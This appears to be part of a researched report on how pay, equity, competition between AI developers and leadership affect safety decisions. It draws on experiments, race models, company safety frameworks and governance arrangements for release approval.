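The effect looks less dramatic when counting transactions instead of people. Yun (2017), in *Profit-based incentives hurt compliance*, reports that people with profit-linked pay and a profit-focused culture followed the policy 63.7% of the time, compared with 85.9% for people with fixed pay and no description of the culture. Some people broke the limit even when they had nothing to gain, perhaps by mistake. Personal attitudes to risk management also affected compliance, and people with longer careers in finance complied more.

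The sizes of the two effects, 25 points for pay and 16 for culture, depend on how strongly the researchers varied each. They paid participants real money but represented culture with a paragraph about imaginary colleagues, which is a weak substitute for years in a real bank. The payments were also modest. Sheedy put the total at about $35,000 for some 300 people, or a little over $100 each, while an early employee's shares in an AI developer can be worth millions. The experiment does show that pay and culture can each change behaviour while the other stays the same. It leaves open whether a good culture helps people on fixed pay, because none of them read the risk-focused description.

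Profit-linked pay also changed how participants saw the culture. In a thesis on the same experiment, Tam (2017) found that it reduced compliance at least partly by changing their perceptions of whether people in that workplace follow the rules. They apparently took the pay scheme as a sign of what the organisation wanted. In the worked example, raising β would then also lower γ. If doubling the reward for speed also reduced γ from 2 to 1.5, safety effort would fall from 4 units to about 0.6 instead of 1.

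A survey of perceived norms would therefore have picked up some of the effect of pay, though a manager reading the results would probably have treated it as a culture problem and ordered training. However, participants reported their perceptions at the end of the session, and someone who had spent an hour breaking the limit may have decided that everybody does it. In that case, the behaviour came before the perception. Research in real banks has also found culture and pay hard to separate. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* found that risk culture and risk structures, which include pay, are distinct but correlated, and that the two together are associated with better behaviour.

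### Paying people for safety

A company could instead reward safety directly. In the worked example, if each unit of safety effort earned a reward of 1 while speed earned 2, the employee with γ = 2 would go back to 4 units of safety. But the company would have to measure safety effort. If it counts completed tests, employees will complete more tests, and the easiest ones may reveal the least.

Banks have tried "balanced scorecards", which base bonuses on sales or profits together with goals such as compliance. In an experiment with 318 finance professionals, Sheedy and Zhang tested a simple scorecard that counted transactions exactly but measured compliance imperfectly. According to MinterEllison's *Time for the financial services sector to embrace fixed remuneration?* (2018), 75% of people on fixed pay complied with the policy every time, compared with 62% on the scorecard. Under a "compliance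 gateway", which generally requires people to meet a compliance standard before they get any bonus, 51% did. The study compared these schemes with fixed pay, so a scorecard could still be better than a bonus based on profit alone.

*Submission to APRA's Consultation* (2019), a response to pay rules proposed by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, describes other measures that are easy to distort. Managers tend to give everyone similar ratings, and may rate their best salespeople generously to keep them. If bonuses depend on staff surveys, employees have a reason to give answers that raise their bonuses, perhaps with encouragement from their team leaders. An AI developer that linked bonuses to its safety culture score could therefore make the survey uninformative.

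Microsoft, which also develops AI models, tied pay to security as part of its response to a 2023 attack on its email service, in which hackers linked to China stole about 60,000 emails from the US State Department. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a federal review board found that the attack was preventable and blamed a corporate culture that put speed to market and new features ahead of security. HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024) reports that from July 2024, security made up one third of the individual performance evaluation behind each senior leader's bonus. Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says "Security is our No. 1 priority"* reports that ordinary employees' work on security would also affect their promotions, raises and bonuses.

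The effect on the chief executive's pay was small. Satya Nadella asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the attacks, but his total pay still rose by more than $30 million (Pringle, *Satya Nadella asked Microsoft to reduce his pay*, 2024). The next year, security counted towards executive pay for the first time. Nadella's cash bonus for that year was $9.56 million, after the board scored his operational performance at about 152% of target (GeekWire, *Satya Nadella's pay tops $96M as Microsoft stock soars*, 2025).

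That operational score determined 30% of the target bonus and financial results determined the rest, according to *Microsoft-Aktie dreht auf*. If security made up a third of the operational score, it was worth about $1.1 million to Nadella, or roughly 1% of his $96.5 million package, which included $84.2 million in stock. His package fell to $90.6 million in 2026, a drop that Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* attributes to weak gaming revenue.

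Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) claims that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers worked on the company's highest-priority security projects. This figure measures effort, not whether attacks became less successful. Microsoft was also under pressure from Congress and government customers, so the bonus rule may have contributed little.

Paying bonuses later might work better than trying to measure safety immediately. A company can hold back part of a bonus for several years and cancel it if harm comes to light, or demand repayment of money already paid. The submission to the Australian regulator cites experimental evidence that this reduces financial risk-taking, but reports finding no research on whether it prevents misconduct toward customers. For an AI developer, the delay would have to be long enough for outsiders to discover what the model can do, and the board would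 have to be willing to take money back from successful executives.

### Careers at AI developers

Reputation and promotion can reward speed even if salaries don't. A team that releases a new model can take credit for it, but a tester who prevents a disaster by delaying the release can't easily show that the disaster would have happened. Interviews with responsible-AI practitioners fit this account, but frontier developers don't publish the promotion records needed to test it.

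There is some evidence that employees who speak up can suffer for it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly over the dangers of AI. In a New York Times report in The Irish Times, based on conversations with a dozen employees of AI companies, colleagues said he had only made public what they had all been saying in a private group chat. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the reporters that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Leahy is an outside campaigner, and fear of seeming alarmist is different from losing a promotion. After Coxon resigned, current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also voiced their worries in public.

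Promotions could also reward caution. The submission to the Australian regulator points out that promotions come less often than annual bonuses, so managers can judge someone's work over a longer period. A developer could wait to see how a model behaves in use before promoting the people who released it. It would also need to promote people whose warnings led to a delay, including some whose warnings turned out to be false alarms. Otherwise, testers would learn to report only problems they could prove.

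### Equity and the fear of disaster

OpenAI and Anthropic pay staff partly in equity, meaning a share in the company's value, and have let them sell some of it to investors. Both plan to list on the stock market within the next year, according to the New York Times report. A successful launch can therefore make employees richer even if their bonuses don't depend on it. Equity can also give employees a financial reason not to criticize the company. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The company said it had never done so, and it dropped the terms.

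Yet despite the prospect of a listing, some AI workers have urged top executives to pause development until better safeguards are in place, according to six people in the same report. Some of these workers presumably own equity that a pause could make less valuable, so their behaviour is evidence that values can outweigh money. However, reporters are more likely to hear from people who object than from those who would rather launch.

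Defenders of equity argue that it should make people careful, because a disaster could destroy both the company and their savings. Some research supports them. *Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety* found fewer injuries where managers had stronger equity incentives, but more where their bonuses were more sensitive to performance. This may be because a bonus rewards this year's results, while a share's value also depends on results in later years.

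The effect of equity on caution depends on what people hold and when they can sell it. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $1 million, and an early release will raise the company's value by 10% if all goes well but reduce it to zero if there is a disaster. The employee gains on average as long as the chance of disaster is below about 9%, since 91% of $1.1 million is roughly what they have now. They would therefore expect to profit from a release with a 1% chance of disaster, even though that risk could be terrible for the public.

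Options make the bet more attractive. If the employee instead has the right to buy those shares for $800,000, the option is worth $200,000 today and $300,000 after a successful release. The employee then gains on average from a release unless the chance of disaster is above one in three. If they could sell their shares or options at the higher price before anyone discovered the problem, even a very likely disaster would cost them nothing. The risk of losing money in a disaster therefore deters people most when they own shares outright and have to keep them for years.

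The harm also has to hurt the company financially. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between profit targets and injuries where injuries could cost a company money or contracts. By the same logic, equity should encourage caution about harms that lead to lawsuits or lost customers, but it would do much less to prevent harms that nobody can trace to a particular model. Shareholders' losses are also limited, because a disaster ten times worse than one that bankrupts the company would cost them no more.

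In the worst outcomes, employees would lose much more than their savings. APRA, the Australian regulator, contrasts bankers with pilots, who have every reason to avoid a crash because they are on the plane. If an AI system could kill everyone, its developers would be in danger too, and equity adds almost nothing to their reasons for caution. But the danger to themselves only makes them more careful if they believe it is real and that their own decision affects it.

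A stock-market listing could strengthen or weaken safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. It would give them quarterly forecasts to meet and make shares easier to sell, although companies usually bar staff from selling for several months after listing. It would also bring more outside scrutiny. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies with more analyst coverage had lower injury rates, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Before the listing, executives have a strong reason to avoid a public disaster and an almost equally strong reason to keep a worrying test result quiet. If they expect a competitor to release an equally dangerous model, they may see little benefit in holding back their own.

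## Competition between developers

If every developer expects its rivals to release dangerous models anyway, they may all take risks that each would avoid if it had no rivals. Economists and game theorists have modeled this problem, and a few researchers have measured how rivalry affects quality in other fields.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's *s* is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

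Suppose Team A has a capability of 0.6 and chooses a safety level of 0.3, while Team B has a capability of 0.5 and chooses 0.1. Their scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the less careful team wins and the chance of disaster is 0.9.

If Team A could see Team B's score, it would cut its own safety level to just under 0.2 to get back in front. Team B could respond by going below 0.1, and so on until Team B has no precautions left to cut. Team A, the more capable team, then wins with a safety level of just under 0.1, but the chance of disaster is still about 0.9. The most capable team wins in every version of the model that Armstrong and colleagues solve. The danger comes from the precautions the leader gives up to stay ahead, and it doesn't require a reckless competitor to overtake the leader.

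How much the leader gives up depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. If Team A leads by a gap of Δ, Team B can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which is also the most it can expect to gain from winning. If it lets Team A win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Team B therefore stops competing once

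*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.1, Team A can keep a safety level of 0.1 at full enmity, 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5, and complete safety at an enmity of 0.1 or less.

This version assumes that the teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't even know that. They think the last case is close to real AI research, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. The table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

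| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Throughout the table, danger rises with the number of teams. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing the same resources among more developers shifts them towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues find an exception. Extra teams reduce the danger if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals.

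Knowing where competitors stand also increases the danger. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut precautions to win, whereas a team without that information chooses one level of safety for every situation.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skimping on safety gives less of an advantage, and the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42% for two teams at full enmity that know each other's capabilities. Some precautions may not slow a team at all.

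The model also has a single winner and a single, irreversible choice. AI developers release new systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals do, and several earn billions of dollars without being first. The model has no customers, courts or regulators either, so its percentages can be used to judge the direction of rivalry's effect but are not estimates of real risk.

### When rivals have a reason to slow down

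*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets competitors revise their decisions and reaches a different conclusion. In its model, two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold represents the progress of safety research and institutions, and it advances more slowly than a company at full speed. Whenever the more advanced company is beyond the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

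In one of their examples, a company developing at full speed adds 2 to its own profit growth rate and takes 1 off its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed. A company that races instead of keeping pace with safety therefore adds 1 to its own growth rate if its rival's speed stays the same. If both companies race, each gains only 0.5, because the other's extra speed takes off 0.5.

What the companies do depends on how these gains compare with the rate at which disasters occur.

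- Below a rate of 0.5, the extra growth is worth the risk even if both race, and they can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping level with safety are both stable. Each company does best by doing what the other does.
- Above 1, endless racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't.

At a rate equivalent to 0.9, two companies that start level with safety would each be worth 0.40 relative to their current profits if both kept to the safe pace, and 0.345 if both raced. But a company with a small lead that slowed down alone, against a rival that always races, would be worth only 0.340. Both companies would prefer that they both keep to the safe pace, but neither has a reason to slow down first.

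Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the finding about knowledge of rivals. If companies can hide their internal models until release, one can build a large lead before its rival notices and responds. At intermediate levels of risk, companies may then keep to the slower pace only if they reveal models soon after building them. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once, so they can't use what they know about a rival to punish it for breaking a deal. Developers make release decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's account of information seems closer to the real industry, although it covers only two companies and the industry has many more.

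Fudenberg and Koh's optimistic result depends on a disaster ruining both companies. If terrorists made a weapon with one developer's model and customers moved to its rival, the rival's profits would rise, so the prospect of such a disaster would give the rival no commercial reason to slow down. They point out that companies would find restraint easier if they also cared about losses to the public. Values can therefore determine the outcome even in a model of competition, because leaders who care about deaths among the public will slow down at a level of risk at which others would keep racing.

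### Emissions tests, proteins and a laboratory race

Competition can make inspectors more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examines vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose a private garage to check whether their car meets pollution limits. The state restricts the price of a test, so garages can't easily compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that ought to fail.

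The researchers analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed, so honest testing lost them more business. The number of competitors each garage had wasn't random, so some of the difference could come from the neighbourhoods and cars rather than competition.

The finding would apply most directly if AI developers could choose among several outside testers and pay the one they preferred. It applies less well to developers that test their own models. A driver wants a pass and does not benefit from a strict test, whereas a company buying access to an AI model has some interest in its safety. It is also illegal to pass a car that pollutes too much, but a developer may break no rule by releasing a model after a short test.

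Hill and Stein found evidence of rushing in structural biology, where scientists race to publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, they used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records standard quality measures for each structure. They estimated each protein's likely importance from what scientists knew before anyone had solved its structure. The proteins that seemed most important attracted more competition, and scientists finished their structures faster but at lower quality.

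Work on promising proteins might be of lower quality because the proteins are harder to study, or because scientists are racing to publish. To separate these explanations, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to publish first. Among these scientists, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker. This is fairly good evidence that racing lowers quality, though these scientists may also have differed from the others in equipment and choice of projects.

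The scientists hurried even though teams beaten to a structure received only roughly 20% fewer citations, as Hill and Stein found in another study, *Scooped!*. A race can therefore affect quality even when the winner doesn't get all the credit. AI differs mainly in what happens after a rushed result. Another team can redo a poor protein structure, and anyone can look up its quality score in the archive. The public has no such score for the safety of an AI model, which makes rushing harder to detect and probably more tempting. A dangerous release may also be impossible to undo.

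*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) simulated an AI race in a game with 338 volunteers, who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

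The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their rival's behaviour in the previous round did. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. This would raise a 50% probability of an unsafe choice to about 65%.

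The evidence is weaker for falling behind, the effect in the paper's title. When both players in a pair had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but the result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

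All the participants had a rival, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without one. Their choices also didn't endanger anyone else, which removes the main reason a conscientious person would refuse to race. Still, the study suggests that one developer's shortcut may encourage another to take one, even if neither especially likes risk.

### Four AI companies in the public record

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its ethics teams and review procedures while they lose influence over decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to look good.

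The study drew on company policies, public statements, journalism and academic papers. Frimpong read these repeatedly and sorted the evidence under five headings: the company's ethics structures, their authority, competitive pressure, the ability to escalate a concern, and what happened to the influence of ethical review.

Frimpong concludes that reviewers at all four companies had less authority than the companies' visible commitments to responsible AI implied. The evidence at Google includes the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell and cuts to teams working on responsible innovation. At OpenAI, it includes the resignations of safety researchers and the leadership crisis of 2023. Frimpong describes Meta as reacting to problems after deployment rather than intervening during development. Microsoft had more mature procedures and fewer visible conflicts, but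 Frimpong argues that rapid deployment still strained those procedures.

The study can't establish that competition caused any of this. It rests on public documents, which seldom show who said what before a decision, and one person did all the coding. Frimpong acknowledges both limits. A bigger problem is that Frimpong picked companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over AI, so the study has no comparison company without a rival or without a controversy. The theory can also easily be made to fit contrary evidence, because Frimpong treats open conflict at Google and the near absence of it at Microsoft as signs of the same process.

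Gebru and Mitchell left Google in late 2020 and early 2021, well before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off the present race. The rush to match ChatGPT therefore cannot explain their departures. Google was already competing in AI research when they left, so the timing does not rule out earlier competition as a factor.

### Rivals in the companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have each stated in writing how a competitor's behaviour could change their own. These statements are stronger evidence than outsiders' guesses about motives, although they show only what the companies think they might do.

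If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

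OpenAI argues that a rival's release would raise the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from another company's model, strict limits on OpenAI's model will frustrate legitimate biologists and do little to stop an attacker.

This reasoning works best when the two models are interchangeable. If each can help with a different part of an attack, an attacker may use both. The reasoning also lets risk accumulate, because several developers could each decide that their own model adds only a little. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit depends on how weak the rival's safeguards are. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still keep the promise. It would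 also have to judge for itself that the drop didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The framework also tells OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk that other companies' models already create whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has begun to revise the framework, so the clause may change.

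Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and added an appendix of commitments that depend on its competitors. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level.

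The table summarises that appendix as of version 3.4 (July 2026). The first two commitments apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
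| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall level of safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

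The last row is the situation that most resembles a race, and Anthropic does not commit to a particular response there. This follows from its argument that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic adds that it could lose the ability to do safety research, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic may also pause in circumstances outside the listed commitments.

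*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone at Anthropic who takes significant responsibility for the change, argues that the old policy was less binding than it looked. Anthropic could always revise it, and earlier versions said the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic would pause alone, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

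Anthropic's promise to be most careful when it has a clear lead fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading developer can take more precautions as its lead grows. But a company can still refuse some of the risks that competition encourages. OpenAI could have promised to keep its requirements whatever others did, at some cost to its business, and Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause. Their leaders' beliefs influenced those choices, especially the belief that the world is better off with their company at the frontier. That belief also suits the company's commercial interests, and it's impossible to tell from the written policies whether the belief or the interests came first.

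### When safety pays

Competition can encourage safety. If customers prefer safe models, developers will compete to provide them, just as airlines compete partly on reliability. Customer demand has already helped some responsible-AI practitioners gain support for their work.

Customers mainly reward safety that protects them. A bank that buys access to a model wants the model to keep account details private and not delete the bank's files. The bank gains almost nothing if the model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and it may be annoyed if the safeguard also blocks harmless requests. The emissions tests followed this pattern, because drivers benefited from a lenient test while everyone else had to breathe the exhaust. Market pressure is therefore likely to improve reliability and data protection faster than it reduces the catastrophic risks covered by the frontier frameworks.

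Regulators can protect people who aren't customers. A rule that applies to every developer also removes much of the advantage of doing less safety work than rivals, since a company that spends a month on a required test knows its rivals must do the same. The protection is weaker if some competitors are outside the regulator's jurisdiction, or if the rule requires only a published policy and lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

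Insurers can encourage caution by charging careful companies less or refusing to cover careless ones. This worked for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, when the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured. But insurers could learn from many boiler explosions, and they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Damage of hundreds of billions of dollars could also exceed what any insurer would agree to pay.

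Developers can imitate each other's precautions as well as each other's shortcuts. To encourage the imitation of precautions, Anthropic has committed to trying to match a competitor's better safeguards, except those that would cost it more than they cost the competitor. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to switch to safe development after their rival had played safe. Neither example shows that developers would match an expensive precaution.

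### Slowing down together

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival developers, according to two people who attended the meeting. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. The Irish Times, which carried the New York Times report of the meeting, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for slower progress. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call.

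Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI.

Altman's offer to slow down alongside rivals is what Fudenberg and Koh's model predicts at intermediate levels of risk, where each company would prefer a slower pace but none wants to go first. If the leaders were sincere, their competitive position held them back more than a lack of concern did. However, a chief executive who did not want to slow down could safely make the same offer if he expected no agreement. To tell sincere offers from insincere ones, outsiders would need to see whether a company accepted a burdensome limit once its rivals had done so.

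An agreement among American companies would still leave out the Chinese start-ups that have produced competitive models. The companies would also need a way to check each other's internal models, since any of them could otherwise keep developing in secret while delaying its public releases.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the New York Times that the companies feared legal trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause. A pact to delay new products can hurt customers much as a pact to raise prices can, and companies could disguise such a pact as a shared promise to be careful. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution. The companies settled without admitting they had broken the law. Their alleged agreement would have slowed a safety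 improvement, whereas AI developers say they want to give safety time to catch up. A court would still have to decide whether a particular agreement did that.

Developers could reduce the legal risk by slowing down separately, each announcing what it will do and under what conditions, as Anthropic does in its appendix. These announcements give rivals some information without a contract, but a company can withdraw its announcement at any time. A government could instead order or authorise a common pace, which would make a private pact unnecessary. Critics warn that this could protect the profits of the leading companies, because newcomers would have to slow down before catching up.

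## Leadership and the authority to stop a release

The chief executives who call for slower AI development run the companies that would have to slow down. Their employees can judge how serious they are by watching what happens when a safety test could delay a launch.

Nearly every company says that safety comes first, so staff learn little from hearing it. *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) argues that employees work out the real priorities from occasions when safety conflicts with speed or cost. If a manager praises careful testing but cuts tests short whenever a launch is close, staff learn that the schedule matters more. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* (Zohar and Luria, 2004) found that groups had a better safety climate when their supervisors put safety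 first in such conflicts. Supervisors' consistency also predicted how much group members agreed about the climate.

### How much leadership matters to safety climate

*How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies on what correlates with a good safety climate. The table shows how strongly six features of the workplace correlate with safety climate, and how much each contributes when all six are used together to explain differences in employees' perceptions.

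| Feature of the workplace | Correlation with safety climate | Share of the explained differences |
|---|---|---|
| General organisational climate (such as good communication and support) | 0.58 | 41% |
| Leadership | 0.48 | 21% |
| Hazardous environment | −0.34 | 17% |
| Coworkers' influence | 0.37 | 11% |
| Job resources (such as control over one's work) | 0.35 | 8% |
| Job demands | −0.23 | 3% |

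The six features explain 43% of the differences between employees, so leadership accounts for about 9% of the total. That figure is probably too low, because employees also rate supportive leadership when they describe the general climate. The quality of relationships with supervisors and teams had an even higher correlation, 0.70, though someone who likes their boss may give generous answers to every question about work.

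Job demands have a surprisingly small share, given the evidence that hurry changes behaviour. This may be because colleagues often have the same deadlines. A manager who imposes impossible deadlines may also get a low score for leadership, so some of the deadlines' effect may appear in the leadership row.

Personality explained only 12% of the differences in a separate analysis. That analysis left out safety consciousness (how aware a person is of safety issues), which had the highest correlation, at 0.80. That correlation is uncertain because only three studies, with fewer than 500 people in total, had measured safety consciousness, but leaving it out makes the 12% a poor measure of how much the person matters.

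He and colleagues warn that their results can't establish causes, because most of the studies measured all their variables at the same time. Employees who feel safe may rate their leaders more highly as a result. The studies also measured staff perceptions rather than executives' decisions.

### Changing what supervisors talk about

Researchers can test whether leaders' behavior affects safety by changing that behavior. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports such tests in an oil refinery, a bakery and a dairy. Workers filled in short forms at varying times of day, noting whether their supervisor had spoken to them in the past two hours and what about. Observers separately recorded whether workers followed safety rules.

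Every two weeks for three months, each supervisor learned what share of these conversations had been about safety. Their managers saw how they compared with other supervisors, expressed approval or disapproval, and set goals with them for the next two weeks. Senior managers received summaries showing that workers behaved more safely as supervisors talked more about safety, and that production did not fall.

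In the refining section of the oil plant, the share of conversations about safety rose from about 35% to 70%, and unsafe behaviour fell from about 20% to almost nothing. In the bakery, the share rose from 54% to 68%, and unsafe behaviour fell from 16% to almost nothing. In the dairy, the share rose from 15% to nearly 50%, but unsafe behaviour levelled off at about 30%. The dairy workers were slowest to give up jamming doors open, which saved them from stopping twice each time they drove a forklift through. A supervisor's attention apparently worked less well against a habit that saved a lot of effort.

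These three projects had no control groups, so other changes at the plants could have contributed. Senior managers were taking an unusual interest in safety, and a multinational that had recently bought most of the bakery was already pushing for improvement. In Zohar's earlier study at a metalworking plant, minor injuries fell in the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, but not in the 18 comparison groups.

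Zohar and Polachek randomly assigned 26 supervisors at a heavy manufacturing company to two groups. Thirteen received two private feedback sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, and 13 received none. Workers under the first group came to see their supervisors as caring more about safety and less about speed. Outside consultants, who didn't know which supervisors had received feedback, rated the safety of each team before and after. The average score rose from 6.0 to 7.8 out of 10 for teams whose supervisors received feedback, and went from 6.2 to 6.1 for the others. One supervisor close to retirement refused the feedback and swapped groups, so the assignment wasn't perfectly random, but the study is still fairly strong evidence that a supervisor's behaviour affects safety.

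The experiments support both the cultural explanation and the rival one based on incentives. Workers' perceptions of what their supervisors valued changed, which is a change in climate. But in the three plants, the supervisors changed because their own managers had begun to judge them on safety, without the plants having to hire more conscientious people.

It's less clear how far this applies to AI developers. A research manager can't see whether a tester has looked hard enough for a dangerous capability as easily as a supervisor can see whether a worker is wearing gloves. The experiments also involved small teams and their immediate supervisors, not a chief executive deciding whether to launch a product.

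### Who can overrule the chief executive

A respected team leader can persuade people to test more carefully without having the authority to stop a release. A director who has that authority may never hear about a problem with the release. The table compares the formal arrangements at four developers as of late 2026. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on the safety frameworks they published in 2025.

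| Developer | Who approves a release | Who can overrule them | Who chooses those people | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The board, and the Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Two formal delays, according to the committee's chair |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of directors | None publicly known |
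| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Senior executives and the board of Alphabet, its parent company | Alphabet's shareholders, with the founders holding about half the votes | None publicly known |
| Meta | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive | Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes | None publicly known against Zuckerberg's wishes |

OpenAI's arrangement is the most elaborate. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that sells the models. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before allowing the conversion. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders'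 profits, in decisions about safety and security. Another confirms that the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever halted a release. He later testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information and had met no pushback. The lack of pushback could also mean that the committee asked for little. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models were delayed, for how long, or whether the delays cost the company much.

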